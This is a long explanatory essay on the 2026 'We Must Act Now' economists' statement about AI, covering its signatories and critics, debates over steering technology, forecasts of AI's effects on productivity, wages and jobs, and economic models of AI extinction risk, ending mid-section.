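"We Must Act Now" is unconditional only in its last sentence, which states that economists, policymakers and technology leaders "must act now", both to understand how transformative AI will affect the economy and to create "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer it towards complementing humans. DeLong found it contradictory to "act" in order to understand, and would have put thought first and action last. Nearly all the refusals concern the steering, which needs more evidence than research does. Research is cheap enough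 to be worthwhile even if the chance of upheaval is 9%, whereas steering an industry in the wrong direction could be expensive.

In *On the strategic function of anodyne statements*, the political scientist Dave Karpf called the text about as anodyne as a document can be. He compared it to political scientists asking governments to fund political science and listen to the results. He thought the organisers wanted the effect of putting an alarming title above a list of Nobel laureates, some of them known sceptics. The title does have that effect, but the request for steering is more contentious than Karpf allowed.

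### The organisers and the signatories

Erik Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which hosted the statement. Ajay Agrawal is a professor at the University of Toronto, and Tom Cunningham is a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. The fourth organiser, Anton Korinek, has the closest tie to an AI company. He was on leave from the University of Virginia to head Transformative AI Economic Studies at Anthropic, according to *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (Buie-Moltz, 2026).

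PYMNTS's *Tech Leaders and Economists Call for AI Guardrails to Protect Workers* counted ten signatories with ties to Anthropic, including co-founder Jack Clark, and six with ties to OpenAI, including finance chief Sarah Friar. They were a small minority of the more than 200 people who had signed at launch. The statement called for guardrails, so it was probably not meant as advertising, though its comparison with the Industrial Revolution makes AI companies' products look important. Silicon Canals noted that these signatories signed as individuals, so their employers did not promise to disclose effects on jobs, slow a product's release or support any law.

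Dean Ball of OpenAI also signed, although he had criticised the Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement for lacking detail. The economists' statement has even less detail, but it does not call for prohibiting anything.

Axios (2026) pointed out that the signatories' politics range from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen and the historian Niall Ferguson on the right. Cowen had objected to the word "extinction" in the 2023 statement, and the economists left the word out of theirs. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun both signed the statement, though they have argued in public for years about whether AI could threaten humanity.

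The most informative signatures are probably those of Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics and had long played down predictions of mass job losses. Acemoglu still doubts that AI will advance as fast as its boosters claim, according to The Next Web, but he worries that it could do to office work what robots did to factories, and do it faster.

The organisers counted 16 Nobel laureates at the launch, according to the Associated Press's *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Besides Acemoglu, Johnson and Krugman, the laureates include Joseph Stiglitz, Michael Spence, Christopher Pissarides and Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank.

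The list then grew to nearly 2,000 names in two days. The new signers included students, so the original 200 are a better guide to what leading economists think.

### How the wording changed

Acemoglu wrote that he could not have signed the initial version and "had a hand in revising it" after the organisers contacted him, whereas most signatories of the 2023 pause letter had accepted a finished text. He did not say which words he changed. He stressed that he agreed wholeheartedly with the ending about steering AI to complement humans, a goal he had advocated for more than a decade.

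Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, guessed that the organisers added the ending to win Acemoglu's signature. He recognised it as the main idea of *Power and Progress*, the 2023 book by Acemoglu and Johnson. His guess is plausible but unproven, because Brynjolfsson had his own reasons for writing the ending. "The Turing Trap", Brynjolfsson's 2022 essay, argued that AI built to imitate people tends to weaken workers' bargaining power, while AI that extends what they can do tends to strengthen it. He repeated the contrast between complementing and imitating humans in the launch announcement.

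Other people declined to sign because of the statement's ending. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, Andrew McAfee (2026) writes that he had expected to sign because Brynjolfsson is his friend, co-author and business partner. He agreed with much of the text until he reached the last clause.

### Lending a name to unknown policies

Smith refused to sign partly because the organisers might later release a second statement with specific policies. Few people would notice who had signed only the first, and he would seem to have endorsed proposals he had never seen. He said he would consider signing once the organisers spelled out their policies. DeLong shared the suspicion and thought the vague text resembled a "marketing funnel" for one faction's agenda, but he was not sure he would have refused, because the statement asked for so little.

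The range of signatories gives Smith some protection. Cowen and Krugman are unlikely to both support the same tax on AI companies, so the organisers could not add one to the statement without losing signatories. But a politician who wanted the tax could say that 16 Nobel laureates had called for action, and signatories who disagreed would have to correct the record themselves.

### Can anyone predict which AI will complement workers?

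AI complements workers when it makes their labour more valuable, and substitutes for them when employers need less of it. Smith argued that people inventing a technology cannot tell which effect it will have. In 1765, James Watt could not have foreseen most uses of steam power. Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would soon replace radiologists, but their hiring and pay rose instead.

DeLong's questions about a new technology help to explain why such predictions go wrong. He would ask how far the price of the product will fall, how much more of it people will buy, and how much human work each unit will still need. Suppose AI halves the labour needed to translate a page. If lower prices lead customers to order three times as many pages, translator employment rises by 50%. If they order only 20% more, it falls by 40%. An engineer may know how much labour the software saves without knowing how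 many pages customers will order.

Smith also doubted that anyone could be trusted to steer technology. He argued that a panel of experts would be guessing about technologies that did not yet exist, and would hand out rewards and punishments almost at random. He pointed to the collectivisation of agriculture and Mao's backyard furnaces as examples of governments wrecking a whole sector. Those are extreme comparisons for a research subsidy or a change to payroll tax, but his point about prediction applies even to modest schemes if officials have to pick the technologies.

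Acemoglu has said that the industry's pursuit of AGI is "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". This undermines the idea that leaving AI alone would be neutral, because AI companies already choose what to build, and he thinks they are choosing badly. It does not directly rebut Smith, since companies can fail to do what they intend.

Smith had already argued that the AI that companies are building now might complement workers, in which case doing nothing could be best. He noted that employment rates for Americans aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54 were about the same as before ChatGPT, and that one recent study found that companies adopting AI hired more than others in their industry. These figures are a good reason to doubt that AI has caused mass unemployment so far, but they are less useful for judging the signatories' warning, which concerns AI radically more powerful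 than today's.

### Acting before the effects are known

McAfee objected to "upstream governance", his term for building rules and institutions before anyone knows what AI will do. He argued that the effects might be small, that existing institutions might cope, or that the new measures might do harm. He cited the 2023 letter calling for a pause as an example of a bad intervention and wondered how many of its signatories still thought a pause would have been a good idea. The example is weaker than it looks, because few of the signatories who spoke to the MIT students had expected a pause or were sure it was the right step.

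He also disliked that the third sentence puts risks before benefits. Most economists think technological progress raises living standards, and he feared they would lose the public argument about this as they had lost the one about free trade. His own version is 82 words long, and the original is 88.

| Point | *We Must Act Now* | McAfee's version |
|---|---|---|
| AI's progress over 10 years | It "may" become radically more powerful | It "is likely to" |
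| Effect on the economy | Could be larger than the Industrial Revolution and much faster | Benefits and shocks "might come quickly" |
| Living standards | Could rise, mentioned after job losses | Will rise, mentioned before any harm |
| What to build now | Incentives, guardrails and institutions to steer AI | Capabilities to respond quickly to problems |

McAfee is more confident than the signatories that AI will become powerful, and he also wants people to act now. They still disagree about the purpose of acting. An unemployment office that could process a million claims in a week would count as both one of the signatories' institutions and one of McAfee's capabilities, but a tax meant to discourage companies from replacing their staff would fit only the original statement.

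John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution was harsher. "You must be kidding," he wrote on X, objecting that policymakers would be steering AI before they had any idea what they were doing. He was glad nobody had steered the steam engine, and blamed steering for destroying nuclear power and holding back technology in Europe. David Henderson, in *This is something*, accepted the statement's first two points but thought "steer" sounded very much like government control. He was disappointed that Cowen had signed, and more disappointed that Alex Tabarrok had, because he considers Tabarrok the stronger believer in free markets. Their signatures suggest that some free-market economists interpreted "steer" more mildly.

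The history of steam does not entirely support Cochrane's argument. DeLong's main worry about AI is a faster version of what happened to Britain's handloom weavers. Machines made the same cloth more cheaply, so the value of the weavers' work collapsed while the price of the food they bought did not. Steam power eventually made their descendants much richer, but that did not help a weaver who lost his living in 1820. Cochrane would need to show that earlier action could not have helped the weavers without also delaying the factories.

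The organisers had anticipated part of the objection. In the launch announcement, Korinek argued that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, but AI might allow only a few years, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Agrawal made a similar point about institutions designed for an older economy. The Associated Press reported that Bengio wrote that people should make democratic choices about AI instead of letting market forces leave most citizens behind. A reader of McAfee's essay answered more concretely that the US Congress had still done nothing about social media's harm to children after more than a decade.

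McAfee's preference for responding later is reasonable if governments can respond quickly, but the reader's example suggests that the American government often can't. Measures that take years to set up but cost little until they are needed, such as a better system for paying unemployment benefits, are therefore easier to defend than early limits on what companies may build.

### What steering could mean in practice

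Smith and Cochrane imagined officials deciding which kinds of AI to allow. A government could instead change prices and let companies decide, much as a carbon tax discourages pollution without officials having to know which clean technology will succeed. That would avoid much of the prediction problem Smith raised.

Acemoglu has long argued that the US tax system encourages companies to replace workers. With Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, he estimated in 2020 that taxes took at least a quarter of what employers spent on labour, but only about 5% of the return on software and equipment. Suppose a worker can do a job for $100,000 before tax and software can do it for $110,000. With a 25% tax on labour and a 5% tax on software, the worker costs the company $125,000 and the software costs $115,500, so it would choose the software. If both tax rates were 25%, it would keep the worker.

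Equal tax rates make little difference when the software is far cheaper than the worker. If it costs $10,000, the company will replace the worker whether the tax is 5% or 25%. Such tax reform would work best for AI that is only slightly better than the people it replaces, and would probably do much less in the future the signatories worry about.

In *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson also propose subsidies for technologies that help workers. A government could, for example, pay for research on software that lets nurses diagnose more conditions themselves. Smith's objection applies here too, because an official would have to predict whether a hospital would use the software to give nurses more responsibility or to employ fewer doctors. Their other remedies include breaking up the largest technology companies, taxing digital advertising and giving people more control over the data that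 companies collect about them. Acemoglu and Johnson rely on voters, unions and campaigners to push governments into acting, which doesn't explain how an official would recognise AI that complements workers.

Governments could instead let companies build whatever raises output most, then share the proceeds. In earlier theoretical research, Korinek and Stiglitz worked out when this would be the better choice. If a government can redistribute income at no cost, it has no economic reason to steer technology, because it can compensate anyone who loses. When redistribution is expensive or politically impossible, steering technology towards work that people can do may leave them better off, even if total output is smaller. Governments also tend not to redistribute income to people in other countries. If an American company's AI replaces a call-centre worker in Manila, the US government is unlikely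 to compensate her.

Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet* collected several proposals for helping people who lose their jobs. The labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards wants to overhaul unemployment insurance and pay for displaced workers to relocate. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, has suggested wage insurance and incentives for employers to hire younger workers. With wage insurance, someone who lost a $70,000 job and took a $50,000 one might receive half the difference, or $10,000 a year, for a limited time. Wage insurance would be useful in a disrupted economy where employers were still hiring, but it would help little if hiring stopped, because only people who find another job receive it.

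Public ownership would still help in that case. Platformer reported support from both American parties for a sovereign wealth fund funded by AI companies. Such a fund could hold shares and pay dividends to every resident, as Alaska does with its oil revenue, so people's income from it could rise as profits grew and wages fell. But the fund would not provide the "meaningful work" that Acemoglu wants to protect. He and Johnson have criticised basic income schemes because they think these accept a future in which most people have little to contribute.

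### Better data and what followed the launch

Brynjolfsson told the New York Times that better data was one of his highest priorities, a request that Smith, McAfee and Cochrane would find hard to oppose. In the launch announcement, Cunningham said that economists were "driving in the fog", but Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, credits the remark to Korinek. Lichtenberg reads the whole statement as the signatories admitting that they cannot see what AI is doing and demanding the means to see it.

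He also describes an obstacle to getting such data. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of how "exposed" a job is to AI. Two use records of what people do with the chatbots Claude and Copilot. A third uses experts' judgments of which skills AI could replace, a fourth uses ChatGPT's ratings of its own usefulness, and the last counts job advertisements that mention AI skills. The measures differ most for the jobs people most often describe as threatened, including telemarketers, tax preparers and writers.

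This would matter for any policy that depends on the data. A government could, for example, extend unemployment benefits automatically when employment in the most exposed occupations falls by 5%. Whether a telemarketer received the extra payments might then depend on which of the five measures the law used.

Brynjolfsson's Stanford Digital Economy Lab already runs a dashboard with the payroll company ADP that follows 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations. A month after the statement, the lab published a revised version of its study of the same question, with more data. The researchers found no widespread displacement, which fits Smith's reading of the employment figures. But they also found that the employment gap for young workers in jobs exposed to AI had widened to 19%.

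## What economists expect AI to do to output and jobs

The signatories of *We Must Act Now* agreed that AI could transform the economy, but their forecasts differ widely. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 1.5% to GDP over ten years. Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, co-wrote a model in which the economy grows by 18% a year once AI can do all human work. At that rate, the economy would be more than five times as large after ten years.

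Korinek presents the 18% as a scenario rather than a prediction. He and Acemoglu could both be right, because they consider different technology. Acemoglu estimates what companies will do over ten years with AI that improves on today's, while Korinek works out what would happen if AI could replace every worker.

### Acemoglu's calculation

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) relies on Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, when a small part of the economy becomes cheaper to run, the whole economy gains in proportion to that part's size. Similarly, a family that spends 5% of its income on petrol is about 1% better off if petrol becomes 20% cheaper.

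He applies this to total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour or capital does not explain:

Gain in TFP = share of work exposed to AI × share of that work profitable to automate within ten years × average cost saving

The first input is about 20%, from a study of which tasks AI could do or speed up. The second is 23%, from a study of when automation is worth its cost. For the third, Acemoglu used experiments in which AI cut the labour needed for tasks such as writing and customer support by an average of 27%. Labour makes up about 57% of the cost of the affected work, so the total cost falls by about 15.4%. Multiplying 20%, 23% and 15.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.71% over ten years.

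Acemoglu considers even that too high. The experiments covered tasks that AI can learn easily because they have a clear measure of success. He expects smaller savings on tasks that depend on context, such as deciding how to treat a patient with several illnesses, which brings his estimate of the TFP gain below 0.55%. GDP should rise by more than TFP because companies would also invest in extra equipment.

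The table shows how the 0.71% changes with the inputs.

| Case | Exposed | Profitable | Cost saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 20% | 23% | 15.4% | 0.7% |
| Twice as much of the exposed work is profitable to automate | 20% | 46% | 15.4% | 1.4% |
| All of the exposed work is profitable to automate | 20% | 100% | 15.4% | 3.1% |
| All three inputs double | 40% | 46% | 30.8% | 5.7% |

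Doubling one input to this formula doubles the estimate, but it remains small. Even if companies used AI for every exposed task, total factor productivity would rise by only about 0.3% a year. A large estimate requires raising several inputs at once.

In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity growth by 0.7 percentage points a year, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). That is about ten times Acemoglu's figure.

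The second input, 23%, looks the weakest because it comes from a study of computer vision, where a company may have to pay for a system that does one job, such as checking ingredients in a bakery. A company can use one chatbot for hundreds of tasks, so a larger share of tasks ought to be worth automating.

The first input depends on the threshold researchers choose. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), which uses Acemoglu's framework with newer data, counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. This threshold separates a job at 49% from one at 51%, although an employer would hardly notice the difference.

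Critics also object to what the formula leaves out. Language Log's *Macroeconomics of AI?* quotes Tyler Cowen, who argued that many of the benefits would come from new goods, which a calculation of savings on existing tasks does not capture. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu claims to assess AI's effect on the whole economy but sets aside the most important ways it could raise growth. AI that helped scientists find a drug for Alzheimer's disease, for example, would do far more than make an existing task cheaper. This is a good reason not to treat 0.71% as a ceiling, though it matters less within Acemoglu's ten years because clinical trials alone can take most of that time.

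### Why Acemoglu kept his forecast

Acemoglu has hardly changed these estimates, although AI has improved a great deal since he first made them. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in June that Acemoglu still expected AI to raise total factor productivity by about 0.55% over ten years, with companies profitably automating about 5% of tasks and GDP rising by 1% or 1.5%.

In October, Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, publicised an essay in which Acemoglu stood by his estimate of AI's effect, 5% of work and 1.5% of GDP. Acemoglu called the estimate "no more than a guesstimate", according to Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*. Suleyman had predicted in May that AI would match people at most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months.

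According to Inc. Russia, Acemoglu based the 5% on two estimates. He expects that by the end of the 2020s AI will be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks, which make up about 20% of American work. Judging by the spread of earlier technologies, he expects companies to automate only a quarter of that within ten years. Power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s, for example, but only half of factories and homes used electricity in the 1920s.

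The quarter is almost the same as the 23% in his paper, but his reason for it has changed. In Business Today's *Don't be taken by the hype* (2025), he attributed the 5% to the fact that much of the exposed work would not be profitable to automate. The essay puts more weight on how long companies take to reorganise. The newer argument is stronger, because the price of using AI can fall quickly while a hospital may still need years to retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for a machine's mistakes.

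Acemoglu also thinks that small errors can wipe out much of the saving. He has dictated to his computer since 1997 because of trouble with his hands. One version of his software was advertised as 99% accurate, which would still leave about three wrong words in a 300-word email. A wrong word can change what a sentence means, and he can't know in advance where the errors are, so he has to reread every email.

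He gave a higher number in July, telling Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief* that 10% of tasks or jobs "can be done by AI" within ten years, "definitely". The newsletter's summary turned this into a prediction that 10% job displacement was likely. Companies can't use AI for more than it can do, so 10% fits between the 20% he thinks AI could automate and the 5% he expects companies to automate. "Definitely" also suggests that he meant 10% as a cautious minimum.

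If he did mean that companies would automate 10% of work, his formula would give a TFP gain of about 1.5%, twice his published figure. He probably did not change his mind between July and October, because the essay was several months old when Suleyman shared it. It appeared in the first issue of a Microsoft AI magazine, which Rediff's *'AI may replace only 5% of human work over next decade'* dates to July.

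Acemoglu told Guggenheim that the acceleration in late 2025 and early 2026 had surprised him, especially in coding. He still thought it unrealistic that AI would do 40% or 50% of entry-level jobs within a couple of years, a claim he attributed to Anthropic's Dario Amodei. But he said the disruption from even 10% would be "huge". The US has roughly 160 million workers, so 10% of jobs would be about 16 million. He could sign a statement about upheaval while forecasting such a small gain in output because a technology that is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces can put many people out of work and add little to GDP.

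### What happens to wages if AI can do everything

Acemoglu's formula is of little use for AI that can do all human work, because it assumes that most of the economy stays as it is. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) instead break all work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine would need. Adding up a column of numbers ranks low and walking over rough ground ranks high. Machines can do every task below a certain line, only people can do the tasks above it, and the line rises as computing improves.

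Wages depend on how scarce human labour is compared with machines. When machines become able to do more tasks, companies can produce more, and because they need every task done, they will pay more for the ones that machines can't do. But workers whose tasks have been automated must compete for the remaining ones, which lowers wages. Korinek and Suh find that the first effect is larger in the early stages of automation and the second is larger later.

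In their simplest example, the economy has equal amounts of labour and machinery. If the wage is 100 when machines can do nothing, it peaks at about 146 when machines can do 29% of tasks. At 50%, the wage is back to 100, although output is double its starting level. Labour is then no longer scarce, and a company can do its next task equally well with a person or a machine, so it pays the same for either.

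Building more machines can offset the downward pressure that automation puts on wages. If the economy had twice as much machinery by the time machines could do half of all tasks, the same formula would put the wage at about 178 instead of 100. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation (the building of more machines, factories and power plants), in which wages keep rising if people build machines fast enough for the remaining human work to stay scarce.

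Once machines can do every job, nobody will pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same work, however many machines there are. Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios, and the outcomes depended heavily on whether any tasks remained that only people could do.

| Scenario | What machines take over | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, but never all of them | Output grows by about 2% a year and wages keep rising |
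| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up; growth reaches 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within five years | Wages collapse after about three years; growth takes off sooner |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail left for people | Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year |

The 18% growth rate comes from assumptions about machines and saving, not from data on AI. Once machines can do all the work, a unit of capital in the model produces half a unit of output a year. From that 50%, Korinek and Suh subtract 10 points for wear and tear and 4 for people's preference for spending now, which leaves 36%. They then halve the result to reflect how people spread their spending over time. If a unit of capital produced 0.3 units of output instead, the growth rate would be 8%. That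 would still be far faster than any growth the US has sustained, but the 18% is too sensitive to this assumption to be quoted as a forecast.

The collapse in wages is more robust, since it happens under full automation however much people save. Even the hopeful business-as-usual result depends on having enough raw materials. Korinek and Suh simulated an economy in which a fixed resource, such as minerals, earns 10% of all income. Machines never take over every task in this simulation, but the shortage of minerals prevents people from building them fast enough, so wages peak after about ten years and human labour stops being scarce after 25.

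Two changes to the model help workers. If machines also automate research, better technology raises the return on every kind of work, and growth may accelerate without limit. Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge, even when a machine could do them. Wages would keep growing if there were enough of these jobs.

### Why the last tasks could hold back growth

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses a similar model but expects much slower growth. He emphasises "weak links", the tasks that limit everything else because they are essential. The idea comes partly from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, however good its other parts were.

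Suppose a report takes ten steps, and each step takes a person an hour. If AI does one step instantly, the report takes nine hours, and the worker can write 11% more reports. If AI does five steps, output doubles, and if it does nine, output rises tenfold. The worker's time stops limiting output only when AI can also do the last step. Automating the ninth step adds far more output than automating the first, so AI can look disappointing for years while automating most of the work.

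The same reasoning explains why cheap computers did not transform growth. Jones points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet productivity has risen far less. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, even as electricity, antibiotics and the internet arrived.

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would make Americans only about 2% richer. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) also reports one of Jones's illustrative calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. That equals about nine years of ordinary growth, but would probably take decades to happen. The blog's author, who edits the journal that published Jones's article, adds that longer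 and healthier lives could matter more than the extra output.

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much automation has contributed to growth. They found that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Automating a task therefore helps mainly because performance on it then improves at the faster rate of machines. If American businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their total factor productivity growth up to 2023.

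They then simulated future growth, which speeds up in both of their main scenarios because automation produces more ideas and the ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, output in the model becomes infinite around 2060. That is impossible in a real economy, but it means that growth in the model accelerates without limit once machines have taken over the last human tasks.

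The historical figures are uncertain because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks businesses had automated in which years, a method they call "heroic". They also label the paper preliminary and warn that the numbers may change. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes an earlier version in which output is just 4% higher by 2040 and explosive growth might be detectable some time after 2100.

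In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor thinks Jones is too cautious about how soon automation will happen. The blogger notes that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, but expects at least 30% by then, mainly because of earlier automation. Jones accepts that AI could eventually cause explosive growth, but he writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

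Jones and Korinek disagree less than it appears from their numbers. Both assume that an economy needs all of its tasks done, which makes the ones that are hard to automate valuable. If people keep some essential tasks for 50 years, growth will look like Jones's slower scenario. If machines can do everything by 2046, it will look more like Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios. Economics can't settle which is more likely, because it depends on how quickly AI and robots learn the hardest tasks.

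### What payroll records show so far

The best-known evidence that AI has started to affect employment comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. They rank occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Software development and customer service rank high, and patient care ranks low. They then use monthly records from the payroll company ADP to compare how employment has changed for workers of different ages in these occupations since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

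In the first version of the study, from August 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to those in less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the exposed occupations had held steady or grown. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab put the relative decline for the younger group at 19% in its revised version of August 2026.

The 19% gap compares employment in two groups of occupations, so it does not mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. Suppose each group employed 100 young people in 2022. If one now employs 110 and the other 89, the gap is 19%, but total employment has barely changed. Some of the gap may also come from companies hiring fewer beginners, without dismissing anyone.

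The researchers could find a large effect on young workers without finding widespread displacement because the effect on total employment could be small. If 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations made up 2% of all workers, a 19% shortfall in their employment would lower total employment by less than 0.4%, even if none of those missing from these jobs found other work. A decline of that size could easily go unnoticed in national employment figures.

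Other researchers have looked for broader effects and found little. A 2025 study by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 Danish occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their time on average, but AI had no detectable effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of American jobs was changing only slightly faster than it had when earlier technologies spread.

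Both studies predate the improvements that surprised Acemoglu, so they are better evidence about the first chatbots than about the AI agents of 2026. But he made a similar point about productivity in his recent essay. Several studies had "failed to find much" gain from AI at most companies, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Discussion Should Focus On 'Pro-worker' Systems To Avoid Widening Inequality* (2026).

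Factors other than AI could also explain the Stanford gap. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, which made it more expensive for technology companies to expand. Many of them had overhired during the pandemic. A tax change also raised the short-term cost of employing software developers in the US from 2022. All three would have hurt young programmers, who are among the workers most exposed to AI.

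The Stanford researchers partly addressed this by comparing workers within the same company. If high interest rates make a bank cut all hiring by 10%, hiring of young workers falls equally in exposed and unexposed jobs, so the comparison removes the effect. In the first version of the paper, the gap also remained when the researchers left out technology companies. The comparison would not help if a company short of money cut junior office jobs before other junior jobs, which it might have done even without AI.

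The gap has grown, which counts against these explanations. Companies should have finished correcting their pandemic hiring by 2026, so a gap caused by overhiring should have shrunk. The extra data in the revised version could explain part of the increase, but AI now seems the most likely single cause. We can't infer much from this about whether older workers will be affected next. Young workers may be losing out because AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge from experience, which would protect older workers as long as that remains true.

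### What economists say when asked about jobs

The economists who signed *We Must Act Now* were self-selected, so they are a poor guide to what the profession thinks. A month before the statement, the Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists whether AI would increase or reduce the number of jobs. Platformer reports that eight expected no net change, five expected net losses, and three expected net growth.

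The panel is too small to support firm conclusions about economists in general. If two of the eight in the middle had expected losses instead, the two largest groups would have been almost equal in size. The panel does show that expecting mass unemployment was a minority view among prominent economists in the same summer that many of their colleagues warned of "large-scale job displacement".

The two positions are compatible because the Journal asked only about the net number of jobs. An economist who expected millions of people to lose their jobs and find new ones could predict no net change and still sign the statement.

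Economists' answers about net jobs are also a poor guide to what they expect for output, since those who gave the same answer may have had very different economies in mind. Acemoglu expects a small gain in GDP and serious disruption for workers, whereas output and wages rise together in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario.

### Which observation would separate the camps

GDP figures will not settle the argument soon. Acemoglu forecasts that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth, and statisticians could not detect an effect that small because US TFP growth often moves by a whole point from one year to the next. They would have a much better chance of detecting Aghion and Bunel's 0.7 points a year. If productivity growth stayed well above its usual rate for five years or more, and nothing else explained it, Acemoglu's forecast would look too low.

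Jones and Korinek both expect growth to pick up as automation spreads, so we could not tell from faster growth which of them was closer to the truth. We could not tell from rising wages either, because the gains could last or, as in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages could rise for a while and then collapse.

The share of tasks that only people can do would be more informative. Korinek and Suh start all their simulations with that share at about 39%. After five years, it would be about 37% under business as usual, 29% in the baseline AGI scenario and zero in the aggressive one. Wages would already have collapsed by then in the aggressive scenario, but an economist could use the share to distinguish the baseline scenario from business as usual before wages collapsed in the baseline one.

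Nobody can measure that share for the whole economy, and existing measures of exposure to AI disagree even about telemarketers. Researchers could instead follow a few occupations in which AI already does most of the work. Suppose AI does 90% of what a junior accountant used to do. If AI improves greatly over the next five years and companies still need a person for the other 10%, that would support Jones. If the 10% keeps shrinking towards zero in one occupation after another, including those that involve physical work, Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios would become much harder to dismiss.

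## What economic models say about slowing AI down

Forecasts of growth or wages leave out what might go wrong, so a government can't use them alone to decide whether to slow AI down. Charles Jones has modelled how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, both economists at MIT, have modelled how quickly to adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. None of the three claims to know how big the danger is, so their models are most useful for showing which assumptions lead to which answer.

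### Jones's trade-off between growth and extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models a society with an AI that raises consumption per person at a rate g but has a chance δ of killing everyone each year it runs. Society chooses how many years, T, to run the AI, then switches it off and permanently keeps the level of consumption it has reached. After T years, consumption per person is e^(gT) times its starting level, and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT).

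The best choice depends on how much people gain from getting richer. Jones uses a standard utility function, which converts yearly consumption c into well-being:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

Death counts as zero well-being, and the constant ū makes life better than death. Risk aversion, γ, sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2 or more, well-being cannot exceed ū, even with infinite consumption.

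Another year of AI raises consumption by g but brings a chance δ of losing everything. Jones calls the value of a year of life v, measured in years of consumption. The gain and the loss would both last forever, so the length of the future cancels out, and it is worth continuing as long as:

δ × v ≤ g

A year of life in the US is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v, the ratio of the two, is roughly 6. If AI raised growth to 10% a year, the highest acceptable risk would be 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7% a year. At a risk of 2%, society should switch the AI off immediately. At 1%, society should run the AI for a while, but v rises as people get richer and have more to lose, and society should stop when v reaches 10.

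How long that takes depends on γ. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), v rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold first. When γ is 2 and today's consumption is set to 1, v equals 7c − 1, so consumption has to grow by only 57%.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Yearly risk | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
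| 2 | 1% | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 2% | 0 | None | 0% |

Jones says he made up the risks of 1% and 2%. Experts can't tell such similar risks apart, yet with logarithmic utility the best choice in the model is to run AI for 40 years if the risk is 1% and not to run it at all if the risk is 2%. The model also makes AI look better than it should, because in it the economy never grows again once society switches AI off.

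### When AI also lengthens life

Jones's second model corrects this by letting the economy grow by 2% a year without AI. Adopting AI now carries a single, immediate risk of extinction, and society should accept it only up to a limit:

Highest acceptable risk = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI)

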